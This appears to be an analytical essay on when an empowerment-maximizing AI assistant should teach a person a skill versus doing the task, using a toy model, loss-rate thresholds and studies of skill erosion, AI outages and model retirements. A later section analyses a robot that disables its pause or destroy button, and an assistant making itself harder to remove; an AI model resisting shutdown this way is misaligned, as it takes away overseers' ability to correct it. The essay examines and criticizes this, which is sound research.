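Tests of empowerment assistants have left out the choice between teaching a person and doing the task for them, but a small model can include it. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) compares this choice to giving someone a fishing rod or a fish, and notes that there is more room for teaching when time is less pressing. The model below does not come from any of the papers, and its numbers are only illustrative.

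### A lesson that lasts

Suppose a person has sixteen possible goals in every period. While the AI does whatever the person asks, the person can reach all of them and has 4 bits of power. A lesson takes up one period. The AI does less of the work during that time, and the person's power drops to 2 bits, as if they could count on only four of the sixteen goals. Without the AI, a novice has 0 bits and a trained person has 3. (On the panel of buttons they had 0.8 and 3.3 bits, but rounder figures keep the arithmetic simple.)

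After each period, the AI disappears for good with a fixed probability d, the loss rate. The assistant maximizes the person's total expected power, discounting each further period by a factor g. The lesson reduces the person's power once, by c = 2 bits, and increases it by b = 3 bits in every period after the AI has gone. (In the panel example b stood for skill, but from here on it stands for this increase.) While the AI stays, the lesson adds nothing, because a trained person and a novice both have 4 bits.

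The chance that the AI is still there after t periods is (1 − d)^t. The lesson's expected benefit in that period is therefore b × [1 − (1 − d)^t], which the assistant multiplies by g^t. The sum over all future periods is

Expected benefit = b·g·d / [(1 − g)(1 − g(1 − d))]

The lesson pays when this is greater than c. Solving for the loss rate gives

d > c(1 − g)² / [g(b − c(1 − g))]

Take g = 0.9. If the loss rate is 1 percent, the expected benefit is about 2.5 bits, which is more than the 2 bits given up for the lesson, so the assistant should teach. If the loss rate is half a percent, the expected benefit is only 1.3 bits, and the assistant should keep doing the task. The break-even loss rate is 0.79 percent, at which the AI lasts 126 periods on average.

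If the loss rate is zero, the lesson has no expected benefit. An assistant that assumes it will always be available therefore has no reason to teach it, however little time or effort the lesson takes and however far ahead the assistant plans.

The formula compares only a lesson now with no lesson, but delaying a worthwhile lesson would not help. Each period of delay postpones the gain, and the AI may disappear before it has taught anything.

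### The effect of the horizon

With a discount factor g of 0.5, the loss rate has to exceed 50 percent before the lesson gives the person more power than doing the task. With g at 0.99, a loss rate of 0.007 percent is enough, and at that rate the AI lasts nearly 15,000 periods on average. With g below 0.4, the lesson never gives the person more power, even if the AI is certain to disappear right after teaching it.

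The break-even loss rate falls this quickly because a longer horizon includes more periods in which the AI might disappear and also extends the time over which the assistant counts the benefit afterwards. When the assistant looks ten times as far ahead, both grow about tenfold, so the break-even rate falls roughly a hundredfold.

Short horizons lead to some bleak choices. If the loss rate is above zero, the AI will eventually disappear, and an untrained person will then have 0 bits of power forever instead of 3. An assistant with g at 0.9 and a loss rate of half a percent still leaves the person untrained, because it expects to disappear about 200 periods from now, when a bit of power counts for less than a billionth of a bit today.

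*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) finds a similar result in economics. It models a manager who decides how much a worker should use AI. Using AI raises output at once, but the worker practices less and slowly loses skill. In the main example, a manager who expects to stay three years has the worker use AI 26 percent of the time, and the worker ends up at 75 percent of their potential skill. A worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14 percent and end up at 86 percent. More generally, when both would choose some AI use but not full automation, the less patient one in the model chooses more AI use at every level of skill.

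Caosun and Aral also show that skill can fall even when nobody is ignorant or misaligned. A fully informed worker may choose a level of AI use that leaves them less productive in the long run than before they adopted it, because they value the early gains more than the later losses. Whether an assistant should arrange this tradeoff on someone's behalf depends on whose discount factor it uses. In Heitzig and Potham's objective, the designer sets the discount factor.

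Their AI never disappears, but their worker still does part of the job, so skill remains useful while the AI is around. In the small model, the AI does everything, so a person's skill is unused until the AI is gone. This difference explains the apparent contradiction with the result for a zero loss rate.

### Keeping a skill in practice

Assuming that a lesson lasts forever favors teaching. Suppose instead that a trained person loses the skill unless they practice it in every period, and that this practice reduces their empowerment by m bits because the AI has to stand aside for a while. After the AI has gone, the person uses the skill every day, so they need no extra practice.

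Practicing in this period matters only if the AI disappears before the next one. The chance of that is d, and the skill is then worth b in every period from then on, or b/(1 − g) in total. Practice therefore pays when g·d·b/(1 − g) is greater than m, which means

d > m(1 − g) / (b·g)

If practice takes away 0.2 bits and g is 0.9, the threshold loss rate is 0.74 percent for someone who already has the skill. For a novice, who has to take the lesson and then keep practicing, the loss rate must be about 1.5 percent before the whole program is worthwhile.

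For a very patient assistant, practice is harder to justify than a lasting lesson. With g at 0.99, the threshold for practice is 0.067 percent, ten times the threshold for the lesson. Patience increases the benefit of practice, but it also makes the assistant count every period in which the person will have to practice. With a lesson, the person loses the same 2 bits however far ahead the assistant looks.

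So even a patient assistant might teach a skill once and then let it fade, if it wrongly assumed the skill would last.

### Skill as a fallback

The closest published parallel, from operations research, is *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), which models a firm that uses an AI for two periods. The AI's output is better than the worker's when it works, so involving the worker then lowers output, but the worker has to do the job alone if the AI fails. Involving the worker in the first period builds the skill the firm may need in the second.

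In the single-firm version, the firm builds skill only as a fallback. It builds none in the last period, because there is no later failure to prepare for. In the first period it aims for enough skill for emergencies, and it aims lower as failures become rarer. It involves the least skilled workers most, since they have the most to learn and the extra skill adds least to their wages.

Singh and colleagues also find that the firm's choice doesn't depend on how good the AI will be in the second period when it works. The small model has the same property. If the AI's help were worth 8 bits in later periods, both the trained person and the novice would have the 8 bits, so the value of the lesson would not change. The AI's future affects the choice only through how likely the AI is to be missing. A better AI today makes teaching less attractive, because a lesson then interrupts more valuable help.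 If the AI could give the person 5 bits now and the lesson still left them with 2, the person would give up 3 bits during the lesson, and the threshold at g = 0.9 would rise from 0.79 to 1.2 percent.

The AI in Singh and colleagues' model can fail in one period and work in the next, whereas the AI in the small model disappears for good. If the small model's AI had temporary outages instead, a lasting lesson would give the novice more power than doing the task only if the AI were out more than 7.4 percent of the time, again with g at 0.9. If the loss is permanent, the threshold is about a ninth as high, because a single loss leaves the novice powerless in every later period.

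### When uneven power counts against the assistant

So far, the assistant has simply added up bits, so it treats a fall from 4 bits to 3 as just as bad as a fall from 1 bit to 0. The aims of Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, by contrast, include protecting a person's last bit of power and limiting trades of power between one time and another.

Their 2026 paper derives three ways of adding up power over time that satisfy most of their axioms. One is a plain sum, one favors uneven power, and one counts unevenness as bad. Heitzig and Potham choose the last. For a single person, with the parameters for aversion to inequality and uncertainty all set to 1, it amounts to replacing P bits in each period with

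−2^(−P)

The value is −1 for 0 bits, −1/2 for 1 bit, −1/4 for 2 bits, −1/8 for 3 bits and −1/16 for 4 bits, so the first bit adds eight times as much value as the fourth.

Having 2 bits instead of 4 because of the lesson now counts as a drop of 3/16, and having 3 bits instead of none after the loss counts as a gain of 7/8. Per period, the drop used to be two thirds of the gain and is now about a fifth. With g at 0.9, the loss rate needed for the lesson to be worthwhile falls from 0.79 to 0.24 percent. If the parameter for aversion to uneven power over time is 2 instead of 1, the required rate falls to 0.07 percent.

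The change favors practice even more, because practice only ever slightly reduces the power of someone who has plenty. The threshold for practice that reduces power by 0.2 bits falls from 0.74 to 0.12 percent.

This is an advantage of Heitzig and Potham's objective over a plain sum of bits, but it depends on the novice being helpless without the AI. A person who gets by reasonably well alone might have 2 bits of power, and 3 after training. If the lesson is so demanding that they can do nothing else, their power drops to zero during it. On the plain scale, the lesson is then worthwhile at loss rates above 7.4 percent. On the scale that penalizes uneven power, the loss rate has to exceed 33 percent, because the lesson is now the period when the person has the least power. An AI with this kind of objective would favor teaching beginners the basics, but it might decide against an intensive course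 for people who already manage alone.

The change also makes no difference if the loss rate is zero, because the trained person and the novice then have equal power in every later period, no matter how the assistant scores it.

### When skill makes the AI more useful

There is one way out of the result for a zero loss rate. People who know how to do a task may get more out of an AI that does it for them, because they give better instructions and notice more of its mistakes. Suppose that skill adds h bits in every period while the AI is present. At a loss rate of zero, the lesson then pays when

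h·g / (1 − g) > c

With g at 0.9, h has to be greater than 0.22 bits. The skill is worth 3 bits when the person is alone, so it only needs to keep about 7 percent of that value when the AI is there.

With sixteen goals, a person can have at most 4 bits of power, so skill can add power only if the novice starts with less. Suppose the novice's requests are sometimes unclear, and the AI produces the right outcome 90 percent of the time. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, the novice then has 3.7 bits. If a trained person gets the right outcome every time, h is 0.3, and the lesson is worthwhile even though the AI will always be there. The assistant would skip the lesson only if the novice's success rate were above about 93 percent.

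A smaller h still helps when there is some risk of loss. An h of 0.1 bits lowers the loss rate at which the lesson becomes the better choice from 0.79 to 0.44 percent. Aversion to uneven power counts against the lesson here, because the extra bits go to someone who already has a lot of power. At a loss rate of zero, it raises the minimum h from 0.22 to 0.58 bits.

The table collects the thresholds. The third column uses the scale that penalizes uneven power, and the others use plain bits.

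| Discount factor | Loss rate above which a lasting lesson pays | The same, with aversion to uneven power | Loss rate above which regular practice pays | Bits that skill must add to the AI's help for a lesson to pay at zero loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 12% | 6.7% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.79% | 0.24% | 0.74% | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.007% | 0.002% | 0.067% | 0.02 |

Caosun and Aral build the same idea into their model. They split the AI's contribution into a part that is the same for every user and a part, β, that grows with the user's skill. Their example of low β is template-based reports, where a senior partner gets little more out of the AI than a first-year associate. Client strategy has high β, because the AI is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. If β is above 1, skilled workers gain more from the AI than unskilled ones. The basic version of the small model corresponds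 to the extreme case where the AI does the whole job and β is zero.

Much of the evidence people cite on this question is about who gains most from AI. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) collects several results. When customer-support agents started using AI, productivity rose by 34 percent among the least experienced and 14 percent on average. Consultants in the bottom half improved by 43 percent and those in the top half by 17 percent. The pattern can change when work calls for more judgment. Experienced programmers accept more of AI agents' suggestions and get results closer to what they intended, whereas less experienced programmers accept more suggestions from simple autocompletion.

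Beginners' larger gains show that AI narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled people, but they don't show that h is zero. For h to be zero, the gap would have to close completely, so that training someone made no difference to what they could do with the AI.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied the gap more directly. They gave twenty professionals at a large technology company the same AI agent and half an hour to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute measure. Without guidance, the agent built this measure from the same data it then used to make predictions, so the accuracy it reported, above 90 percent, was meaningless.

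Eleven of the fifteen notebooks with a trained model contained this error. Two of the eight people with more data-science expertise realized that their model was circular, and none of the twelve with less expertise did. The experts' work scored slightly higher for validity (59 percent versus 50), and they understood much more of what they had produced. But half of the novices finished a complete working analysis with example outputs, compared with two of the eight experts.

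So the sign of h depends on what counts as an outcome. Skill seems to have hindered people in finishing a notebook, at least with only thirty minutes to work, but it probably helped them produce a prediction that someone can rely on. Twenty people, who rated their own expertise, are too few to settle the matter. Skill also didn't help the experts who didn't use it. Three of the eight experts showed no understanding of their own results, and one of those three had handed the work to several agents and run out of time before checking it.

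Two other sources suggest that h is positive, though neither measures it. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 code changes that AI agents wrote and software projects accepted. Core developers reviewed the agents' work in more depth and had more success getting it merged, while occasional contributors tended to merge code before they finished verifying it. Core developers also know the project better and have more say in it, so skill may not fully explain the difference. In *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026), teams in a data-science competition reported that agents often proposed elaborate data processing that lowered their scores, and that knowledge of the subject worked better. These self-reports describe the agents available at the time. An agent that makes fewer mistakes leaves less for a skilled person to catch, so h may shrink as AI improves.

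Even a large h might not lead to the kind of teaching people have in mind. If a short lesson in phrasing requests brought the novice up to 4 bits, the assistant would have no reason to teach more, and the novice would still have 0 bits without the assistant. The exception improves the novice's unassisted competence only when checking the AI's work takes much the same knowledge as doing the work.

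### What the model leaves out

The thresholds are no more reliable than the invented costs and benefits used to calculate them. With the panel's figures for the novice and the trained person, b is 2.5 instead of 3, and the lesson's threshold at g = 0.9 is 0.97 percent instead of 0.79 percent. If the lesson works only half the time, the threshold is 1.7 percent. The numbers help show how strongly the answer depends on the horizon and the loss rate, but they should not guide decisions about a real assistant.

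A more serious problem is the assumption that the novice never recovers. People who lose their AI may find a book, a teacher or another AI. Suppose that after the loss the novice needs ten periods to catch up with the trained person, and has no power until then. The threshold at g = 0.9 rises to 1.3 percent. At g = 0.99 it rises about elevenfold, from 0.007 to 0.076 percent, because most of the benefit that a patient assistant counted on lay in the distant future, when the novice will now have caught up. Teaching is therefore most valuable for skills that people cannot easily pick up later, when they need them.

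The small model also treats skill as either present or absent. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), skill changes gradually with use and disuse, and *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) gives relearning and forgetting separate speeds. The small model also assumes that the pupil can learn without effort. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people decide how hard to work before they know whether the AI will help, and more effort makes them more likely to improve. A real assistant might offer a lesson and find that the person would rather have the task done.

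Skill can also be valuable in parts of life that don't involve the assistant. Caosun and Aral add a term for this value, giving side projects and the ability to understand things independently as examples, and find that the more workers value their skill, the less they choose to use AI. When Singh and colleagues allow workers to change jobs, firms have a reason to build skill even in the last period, because workers prefer jobs that teach them something. An empowerment measure could count these benefits towards h if its designer listed the relevant goals.

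Finally, the loss rate is fixed, whereas a real assistant might be able to change it. Heitzig and Potham analyze a robot that can disable a button that would destroy it, and find that in most cases it would disable the button, because the person has more power with the robot than without it. An assistant with a similar choice could make itself harder to remove, which would protect the person from losing its help and give it less reason to teach.

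## What should the assistant assume about its own future availability?

Heitzig and Potham expect their system to teach useful skills, but they would have to change it to give it an incentive to make people less dependent on it. These statements are compatible if they mean skills that are useful while the AI is available. For the AI to have a reason to teach skills that people need only after it is gone, they would have to make it plan for its own disappearance.

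In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham outline two ways to do this in a few sentences each, but they don't work out how the AI would then behave.

### Assuming that it will break down

The first method adds breakdowns to the AI's predictions. The designer wraps the AI's learned world model in a second model, in which the AI has a fixed chance at every step of becoming defunct, temporarily or permanently, and does nothing while defunct. This changes only the AI's forecasts, not its actual reliability. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham wrote that the method "will prevent" the AI from making people too dependent on its presence, but in 2026 they softened this to "should".

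The condition is that the chance of a breakdown at each step must be greater than 1 − γ_r, where γ_r is the AI's discount factor. With γ_r at 0.99, that chance must be above 1 percent, so the AI's expected lifetime is less than 100 steps. Its effective horizon, the span of time that effectively counts in its decisions, is also 100 steps, because the weights on all future steps add up to 100. The condition therefore means that the AI's expected lifetime is shorter than its effective horizon. If breakdowns are permanent, a rate of exactly 1 percent puts almost half of the AI's total weight on the future after its failure.

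A lesson is usually worthwhile under a far less pessimistic assumption than that. In the small model, with the same discount factor, the lesson was worthwhile at a loss rate of 0.007 percent, about 150 times lower.

Exaggerating the loss rate does little harm if it only leads to an unnecessary lesson, because the person takes the lesson once. It does more harm when it leads to regular practice. Suppose the true loss rate is 0.1 percent and the person already has a skill worth 3 bits when they are alone. At the true rate, one step of practice is worth about 0.3 bits as insurance, but an AI that assumes a rate of 1 percent values it at almost 3 bits. That AI would withhold help worth 2 bits at every step, cutting the person's power from 4 bits to 2. It would do this for a thousand steps on average, though most people would look for another assistant long before then.

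An exaggerated loss rate also makes the AI undervalue its own future help. At an assumed rate of 1 percent, its effective horizon for tasks that only it can do shrinks from 100 steps to about 50. It might turn down a long project that it could have finished.

A pessimistic assumption still has some merit, because the designer may not know the true rate and a person who has lost a skill may find out too late that they needed it. The rate in the wrapper is also fixed, so the AI cannot lower it by making itself harder to remove.

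But a realistic assistant can also be uncertain, and this uncertainty has much of the same effect. Suppose the assistant is 99 percent sure that it will always be available and gives a 1 percent chance to a loss rate of 10 percent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lesson's expected benefit is 2.7 bits, more than the 2 bits it takes away. Practice is worth about 0.3 bits per step at first, but its value falls to almost nothing after fifty steps because each step without a loss makes the 10 percent loss rate less likely. This assistant would teach early and then gradually stop insisting on practice.

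### Assuming that it will turn hostile

In the second device, a flag in the world model marks the robot as corrupted. At each step the flag has a small chance of switching on, and it never switches off. Once corrupted, the robot tries to minimize human power, so it has to prepare for this while it is still healthy.

While the flag is on, the calculation reverses the sign of human power, so the corrupted robot's best plan is to disempower people. When the healthy robot looks ahead to a corrupted future, a second reversal is supposed to make that plan's success count as a loss.

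This favors different preparations than the first device does. If the AI breaks down, a trained person can still work the button panel alone and has 3 bits of empowerment. But if a hostile AI controls the panel, the same skill may be useless, and a lock that keeps the AI away from the buttons would help more than any number of lessons. The lessons that would still help are those on noticing bad advice and disconnecting the machine.

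The 2026 version of the recipe also appears to contain a mistake. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham reversed the sign of a plain sum over time, which gives sensible totals, but in 2026 they reverse the sign of long-term power in bits, which is the logarithm of such a sum. With γ_r at 0.99 and the aversion parameters at 1, a person who has 4 bits of power forever gets a long-term score of about −2.6, because the formula subtracts 6.6 for the length of the horizon. If a corrupted robot keeps the person at 0 bits forever, the score is −6.6, which the reversal turns into +6.6. Taken literally, the formula would make the healthy robot prefer to be corrupted. Reversing the sign before taking the logarithm would fix this.

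### Preventing the loss

Both devices model failure as a random event. But people also switch machines off on purpose, and an assistant may be able to stop them. Heitzig and Potham analyze this case in a proposition about a robot with a pause button and a destroy button.

The robot decides which of the buttons will work. The person has more power while the robot is active (100 in the main numerical example) than while it is paused or after it has been destroyed (90). These figures make most sense as numbers of attainable goals, which is how the 2025 paper uses them, since 100 bits would be an astronomical amount of power. A working button itself adds 1 to the person's power, because it gives them one more thing they can choose to do. With the pause button enabled, the person has 101 while the robot is active and 91 while it is paused. With both buttons disabled, the person has 100 all the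 time.

Whether the extra choice is worth having depends on how much time the robot expects to spend paused. If the person pauses it with probability p at each step, p is also the share of time it spends paused in the long run. With γ_r at 0.99, the robot leaves the pause button enabled only if p is below about 1/11. Heitzig and Potham also give an approximate condition for large amounts of power:

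p < 1 / (γ_r × gap)

The gap is the difference between the person's power with and without the robot active. A gap of 10 gives a limit of about 10 percent, which is close to the exact figure. If a lesson raises the person's unassisted power from 90 to 98, the gap falls to 2 and the limit rises to about 50 percent. The table gives the limits from the exact equations, with the assisted power fixed at 100.

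| Person's power without the robot | Highest chance of being paused at which the robot leaves the pause button enabled |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1% |
| 90 | 9% |
| 95 | 19% |
| 98 | 50% |
| 99 | Any chance |

Teaching therefore makes the assistant easier to switch off. This also holds for the people in the small model when their power is measured in bits, on the scale that penalizes uneven power. If the pause button adds one bit, the robot would disable it for a novice with 0 bits of unassisted power whenever p is above 7 percent, but never for a trained person with 3 bits.

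The destroy button is a harder case because the loss is permanent. Heitzig and Potham calculated in 2025 that if the chance of being paused is 1 percent and the chance of being destroyed is 0.1 percent, the robot enables the destroy button only for a person who can reach at least 92 of the 100 goals without the robot. If the chance of being destroyed is also 1 percent, the robot disables the button even for someone who needs no help, because destroying the robot would also remove its buttons, and deciding whether to pause it counts among the person's choices.

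Teaching and prevention are partly substitutes. An assistant has little reason to disable its pause button if it has already taught the person, and it has one less reason to teach if it has disabled both buttons and no longer expects to be switched off. The proposition doesn't include lessons, so it doesn't show which the robot would choose. But in the example, disabling the pause button reduces the person's options by one in 101, and a lesson could easily reduce their power by more than that while it lasts. If the designer puts the off switch out of the robot's reach, the robot can't prevent shutdown, so teaching becomes more attractive.

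### What a request to shut down reveals

Research on shutdown generally sets a stricter standard. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), an AI should shut down safely when someone activates its shutdown mechanism, should neither block nor force that activation, and should otherwise work effectively. Heitzig and Potham's robot fails the second requirement whenever it disables a button.

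They acknowledge that the robot would sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused. They aren't sure this is undesirable, because the robot would refuse only when refusing increases human power as their formula measures it. This defense depends on the robot estimating its own usefulness correctly. A robot that wrongly estimates that it gives the person ten extra goals may disable the button that would let the person correct the mistake.

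*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives a reason to comply that the proposition leaves out. An agent that expects to do better by continuing may resist shutdown as long as nobody has asked it to stop. But a request is credible evidence that something may be going wrong, and if the possible harm is catastrophic, an agent that cares about people's preferences may want to shut down. Heitzig and Potham's robot can't draw this conclusion because it is designed to form no beliefs about what people want. In its model, a person presses the shutdown button with the same fixed probability whether the robot is helping or doing harm.

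### How often do people lose access to AI?

The right assumption also depends on how often AI services are disrupted. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) presents a registry of outages at 30 providers of AI and related infrastructure since January 2025. By late October 2026, it listed 175 disruptions of OpenAI's services for developers that lasted between one hour and one day, totaling 887 hours. Anthropic had 303, totaling 838 hours. If none of a company's disruptions overlapped, each company had one in progress about 5 percent of the time. Many disruptions affect only part of a service, so each service was probably completely unavailable less often than that.

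Outages this frequent could justify some teaching. They are below the small model's threshold of 7.4 percent at a discount factor of 0.9 but above its threshold of 0.7 percent at 0.99, so a patient assistant would teach if it were the person's only source of help. A second provider weakens this case, because two services that each fail 5 percent of the time would fail together only about 0.25 percent of the time if their outages were unrelated. Their outages aren't entirely unrelated, though. Most status reports give no cause, but 27 percent of disruptions with a stated cause came from cloud services that the AI companies depend on, and several companies may use the same one.

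Wu also studied how AI outages affect work, using programs that trade automatically on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of operators releasing new trading programs fell to 67 percent of its usual level, and it was 66 percent two days later. Programs that were already running kept trading as normal. Wu can't see which operators use AI, and an hourly analysis showed a drop during OpenAI's outages but no clear drop when all vendors were pooled. Still, the pattern fits people putting off writing code until the AI is back.

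*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit in a small diary study. Ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, agreed to work without language models for four days. Some postponed tasks until the study was over, and others gave them up or accepted lower quality. One student who had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT had little desire to learn how, because "ChatGPT helps me so well anyway". Users also make assumptions about availability, so an assistant that expects to become unavailable may have trouble teaching someone who assumes they can keep using it.

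Governments can also cut off access. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the ban's effect on 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that they found experienced developers were no less productive overall, though slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging, while less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) notes that the study covered only a short period. The study is also a poor guide to losing access today, because AI now does much more of a programmer's work than it did in 2023.

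### Retired models and restricted access

Companies withdraw individual models much more often than governments ban them. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI had already removed GPT-4o in August 2025, then brought it back for paying users after they objected (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). By the second removal, only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day. The GPT-5.1 models left ChatGPT on March 11, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use the withdrawn models through OpenAI's programming interface.

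Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired. Requests to a retired model fail. An earlier version of the policy, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, promised at least six months' notice and guaranteed that each new model would be available for at least a year. Retirements can break what people have built. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers of its automation service that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they switched it to a newer model.

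In most of these cases, people lost a particular model and could replace it with a successor. An assistant that ignores its successors will overestimate how helpless people will be without it. It will then teach too much and have too strong an incentive to disable its off switch. In the proposition about buttons, a successor or a competing service, like teaching, raises the person's power when this particular robot is off, so the robot can safely let people pause it. Unlike teaching, it does not improve what the person can do unassisted.

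Model retirements also affect which skills are worth teaching. Tricks for getting good answers out of one model may not work on the next, so knowing how to check an answer is more likely to remain useful.

Some people never get access. According to the community-run website endoflife.date, Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 only to approved customers. Usage limits and prices can also reduce access without ending it. Someone who can afford an assistant only half the time is in much the same position as someone whose assistant is unavailable half the time. The six changes to usage limits and access that Wu lists for 2026 all seem to have given users more, but later changes could give them less.

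The loss rate in the small model covers only permanent loss of AI help. Most people who have used ChatGPT since its release in November 2022 have not permanently lost access to AI. But four years is only about fifty months, and even at a loss rate of 1 percent per month, a user would have about a 60 percent chance of keeping access that long.

Given this uncertainty, a patient assistant would have reason to teach even without exaggerating the rate at which AI access is lost. With a discount factor of 0.99 per month, the lesson in the small model is worthwhile if AI help is likely to disappear more often than about once in 1,200 years, or about once in 110 years if a novice would catch up within ten months of losing the AI. Nobody has good evidence that access to AI is that secure. With a discount factor of 0.9 per month, the lesson is worthwhile only if the AI will last less than about ten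 years on average, and four years of experience is too little to show whether it will.

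## How do skills grow and fade when an AI does part of the work?

Besides estimating how long it will be available, an assistant has to predict how a person's skill will change in the meantime. If its world model treats skill as fixed, it could do someone's job for years without predicting that the person will forget how to do it.

Several models published in 2026 each give explicit rules for how skill changes with use of AI. A planner that lacks such rules could adopt them. The models describe learners, workers and firms rather than empowerment, and most of their numbers are illustrative.

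### Practice and disuse

The simplest rule for how skill changes comes from Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*. Skill is a number between a floor and 1. When people work alone, the gap between their skill and 1 closes at a steady rate, and when they use AI, their skill falls toward the floor at the same rate. With a rate of 10 percent a week and a floor of 0, someone at 0.6 rises to 0.64 after a week of working alone, or drops to 0.54 after a week with AI. The paper cites earlier estimates that unused cognitive skills lose half their strength in weeks to months.

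In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi let a person do both in the same period. The person delegates a share p of the tasks to the AI and does the rest alone. With s for skill,

Change in skill = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δ·p·s]

The first term in the brackets represents practice, which helps most when the person does many tasks alone and still has a lot to learn. The second represents disuse, and Δ sets its weight (Δ = 2 in the main example). The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1.

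If p never changes, skill settles at the same level wherever it starts. That level is 0.67 for someone who always delegates 20 percent of the tasks and 0.54 for someone who always delegates 30 percent. So a steady habit of delegating lowers the level at which skill settles.

### Reliance that feeds on itself

People don't keep p fixed, though. They delegate more when the AI seems to do better work than they do. Huang and Vishnoi measure the error in a person's work as (1 − s)² and the error in the AI's work as (1 − a)², where a is the AI's skill. Then

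Change in p = κ·p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

where κ is how quickly people adjust, 3 in the main example. Reliance grows as long as the person is worse than the AI and shrinks once the person is better.

Suppose a learner with a skill of 0.4 delegates 30 percent of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5. The practice term is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, and the disuse term is 2 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.24. The practice term is larger, so skill rises by 0.24 × 0.18, or about 0.04. But the AI's errors are smaller than the learner's (0.25 against 0.36), so the delegated share also rises, by about 7 percentage points. In the next period the learner practices less and skill barely grows. By the third period skill is falling, which makes the AI look even better by comparison.

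The table follows this learner and three others who start with the same skill. Its values come from applying the rules once per period, which roughly approximates the continuous equations. Each cell gives skill, then the share of tasks delegated.

| Period | AI skill 0.5, delegates 20% at first | AI skill 0.5, delegates 30% at first | AI skill 0.6, delegates 20% at first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
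| 0 | 0.40, 20% | 0.40, 30% | 0.40, 20% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.51, 27% | 0.45, 41% | 0.50, 37% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.55, 24% | 0.42, 50% | 0.45, 51% | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.62, 14% | 0.29, 78% | 0.26, 90% | 0.87 |

With the weaker AI, a learner who starts by delegating 20 percent becomes better than the AI and then relies on it less and less, but one who starts at 30 percent never catches up. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single curve separates the starting points that lead to full skill from those that lead to full delegation and no skill. For a learner with a skill of 0.4, they estimate that the curve lies at about 24 percent delegation. The curve is lower for people with less skill, so beginners are most at risk.

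Learners get little warning from early results that the AI's help is slowing their learning, because people rarely see how they would have done without it. In the 30 percent case, the help lowers the average error from 0.36 to 0.33 at the start. One period later, the average error is 0.29 with the AI, but it would have been 0.21 without it.

Frigerio and colleagues find a similar trap for whole populations. In their model, people compare themselves with a randomly chosen person and tend to copy whoever is doing better. The benefit of working alone is proportional to skill. The benefit of using AI is fixed, minus a penalty that grows as more people use it, because AI-assisted work is often alike and originality has value. If skill loss outweighs this penalty, a population can settle into either low AI use with high skill or high AI use with low skill.

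The second state is harder to leave than to enter. In the main example, a fully skilled person working alone earns 1. In the simplest version of the model, a population with little AI use mostly keeps working alone until the benefit of AI reaches about 0.93. It then switches to widespread AI use and doesn't switch back until the benefit falls to about 0.33. An intervention that would have prevented the change may therefore be far too weak to undo it. Making AI output more varied weakens the penalty for using AI, which makes widespread use even harder to reverse.

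### When a more capable AI leaves people less skilled

In the table, raising the AI's skill from 0.5 to 0.6 puts the learner who starts at 20 percent delegation on the low-skill path. At a skill of 0.4, the dividing curve drops from about 24 percent delegation to about 10 percent. Reliance keeps growing until the person is better than the AI, and a better AI is harder to surpass. Meanwhile, the growing reliance takes away the practice the person needs to surpass it. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for any starting point short of full skill or zero delegation, there is an AI good enough to put the learner in the low-skill region.

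A more capable AI can also look helpful for longer. Its help must stop being beneficial by the time the learner would have overtaken it without any AI. In the example, a learner without AI would overtake an AI at 0.5 in less than one period and an AI at 0.8 in between four and five periods.

Skill loss can eventually lower the output that the AI was meant to raise. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong assume that people choose how much effort to make, stopping when more isn't worth the trouble. Output depends on their effort plus a contribution from their skill and the AI. Skill moves up a level at a rate that increases with effort and down a level at a constant rate, so a person who can rely on the AI instead of making an effort stops improving.

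A small invented case shows how this works. Suppose each unit of effort, skill or AI help adds 1 unit of output up to a total of 10, and 0.8 after that. Effort costs 0.9 per unit, so people stop working once the total reaches 10. Skilled people contribute 8 units without effort and beginners contribute none. Beginners become skilled at a rate of 0.1 plus 0.2 for each unit of effort, and skilled people become beginners again at a rate of 1. In the long run:

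| AI's contribution | Beginner's effort | Share of people who are skilled | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 63% | 10.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 41% | 11.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 9% | 10.6 |
| 12 | 0 | 9% | 12.2 |

Improving the AI from 7 to 10 lowers average output because it leaves fewer people skilled, even though it doesn't lower anyone's output at a given level of skill. Aouad and colleagues compare this with Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

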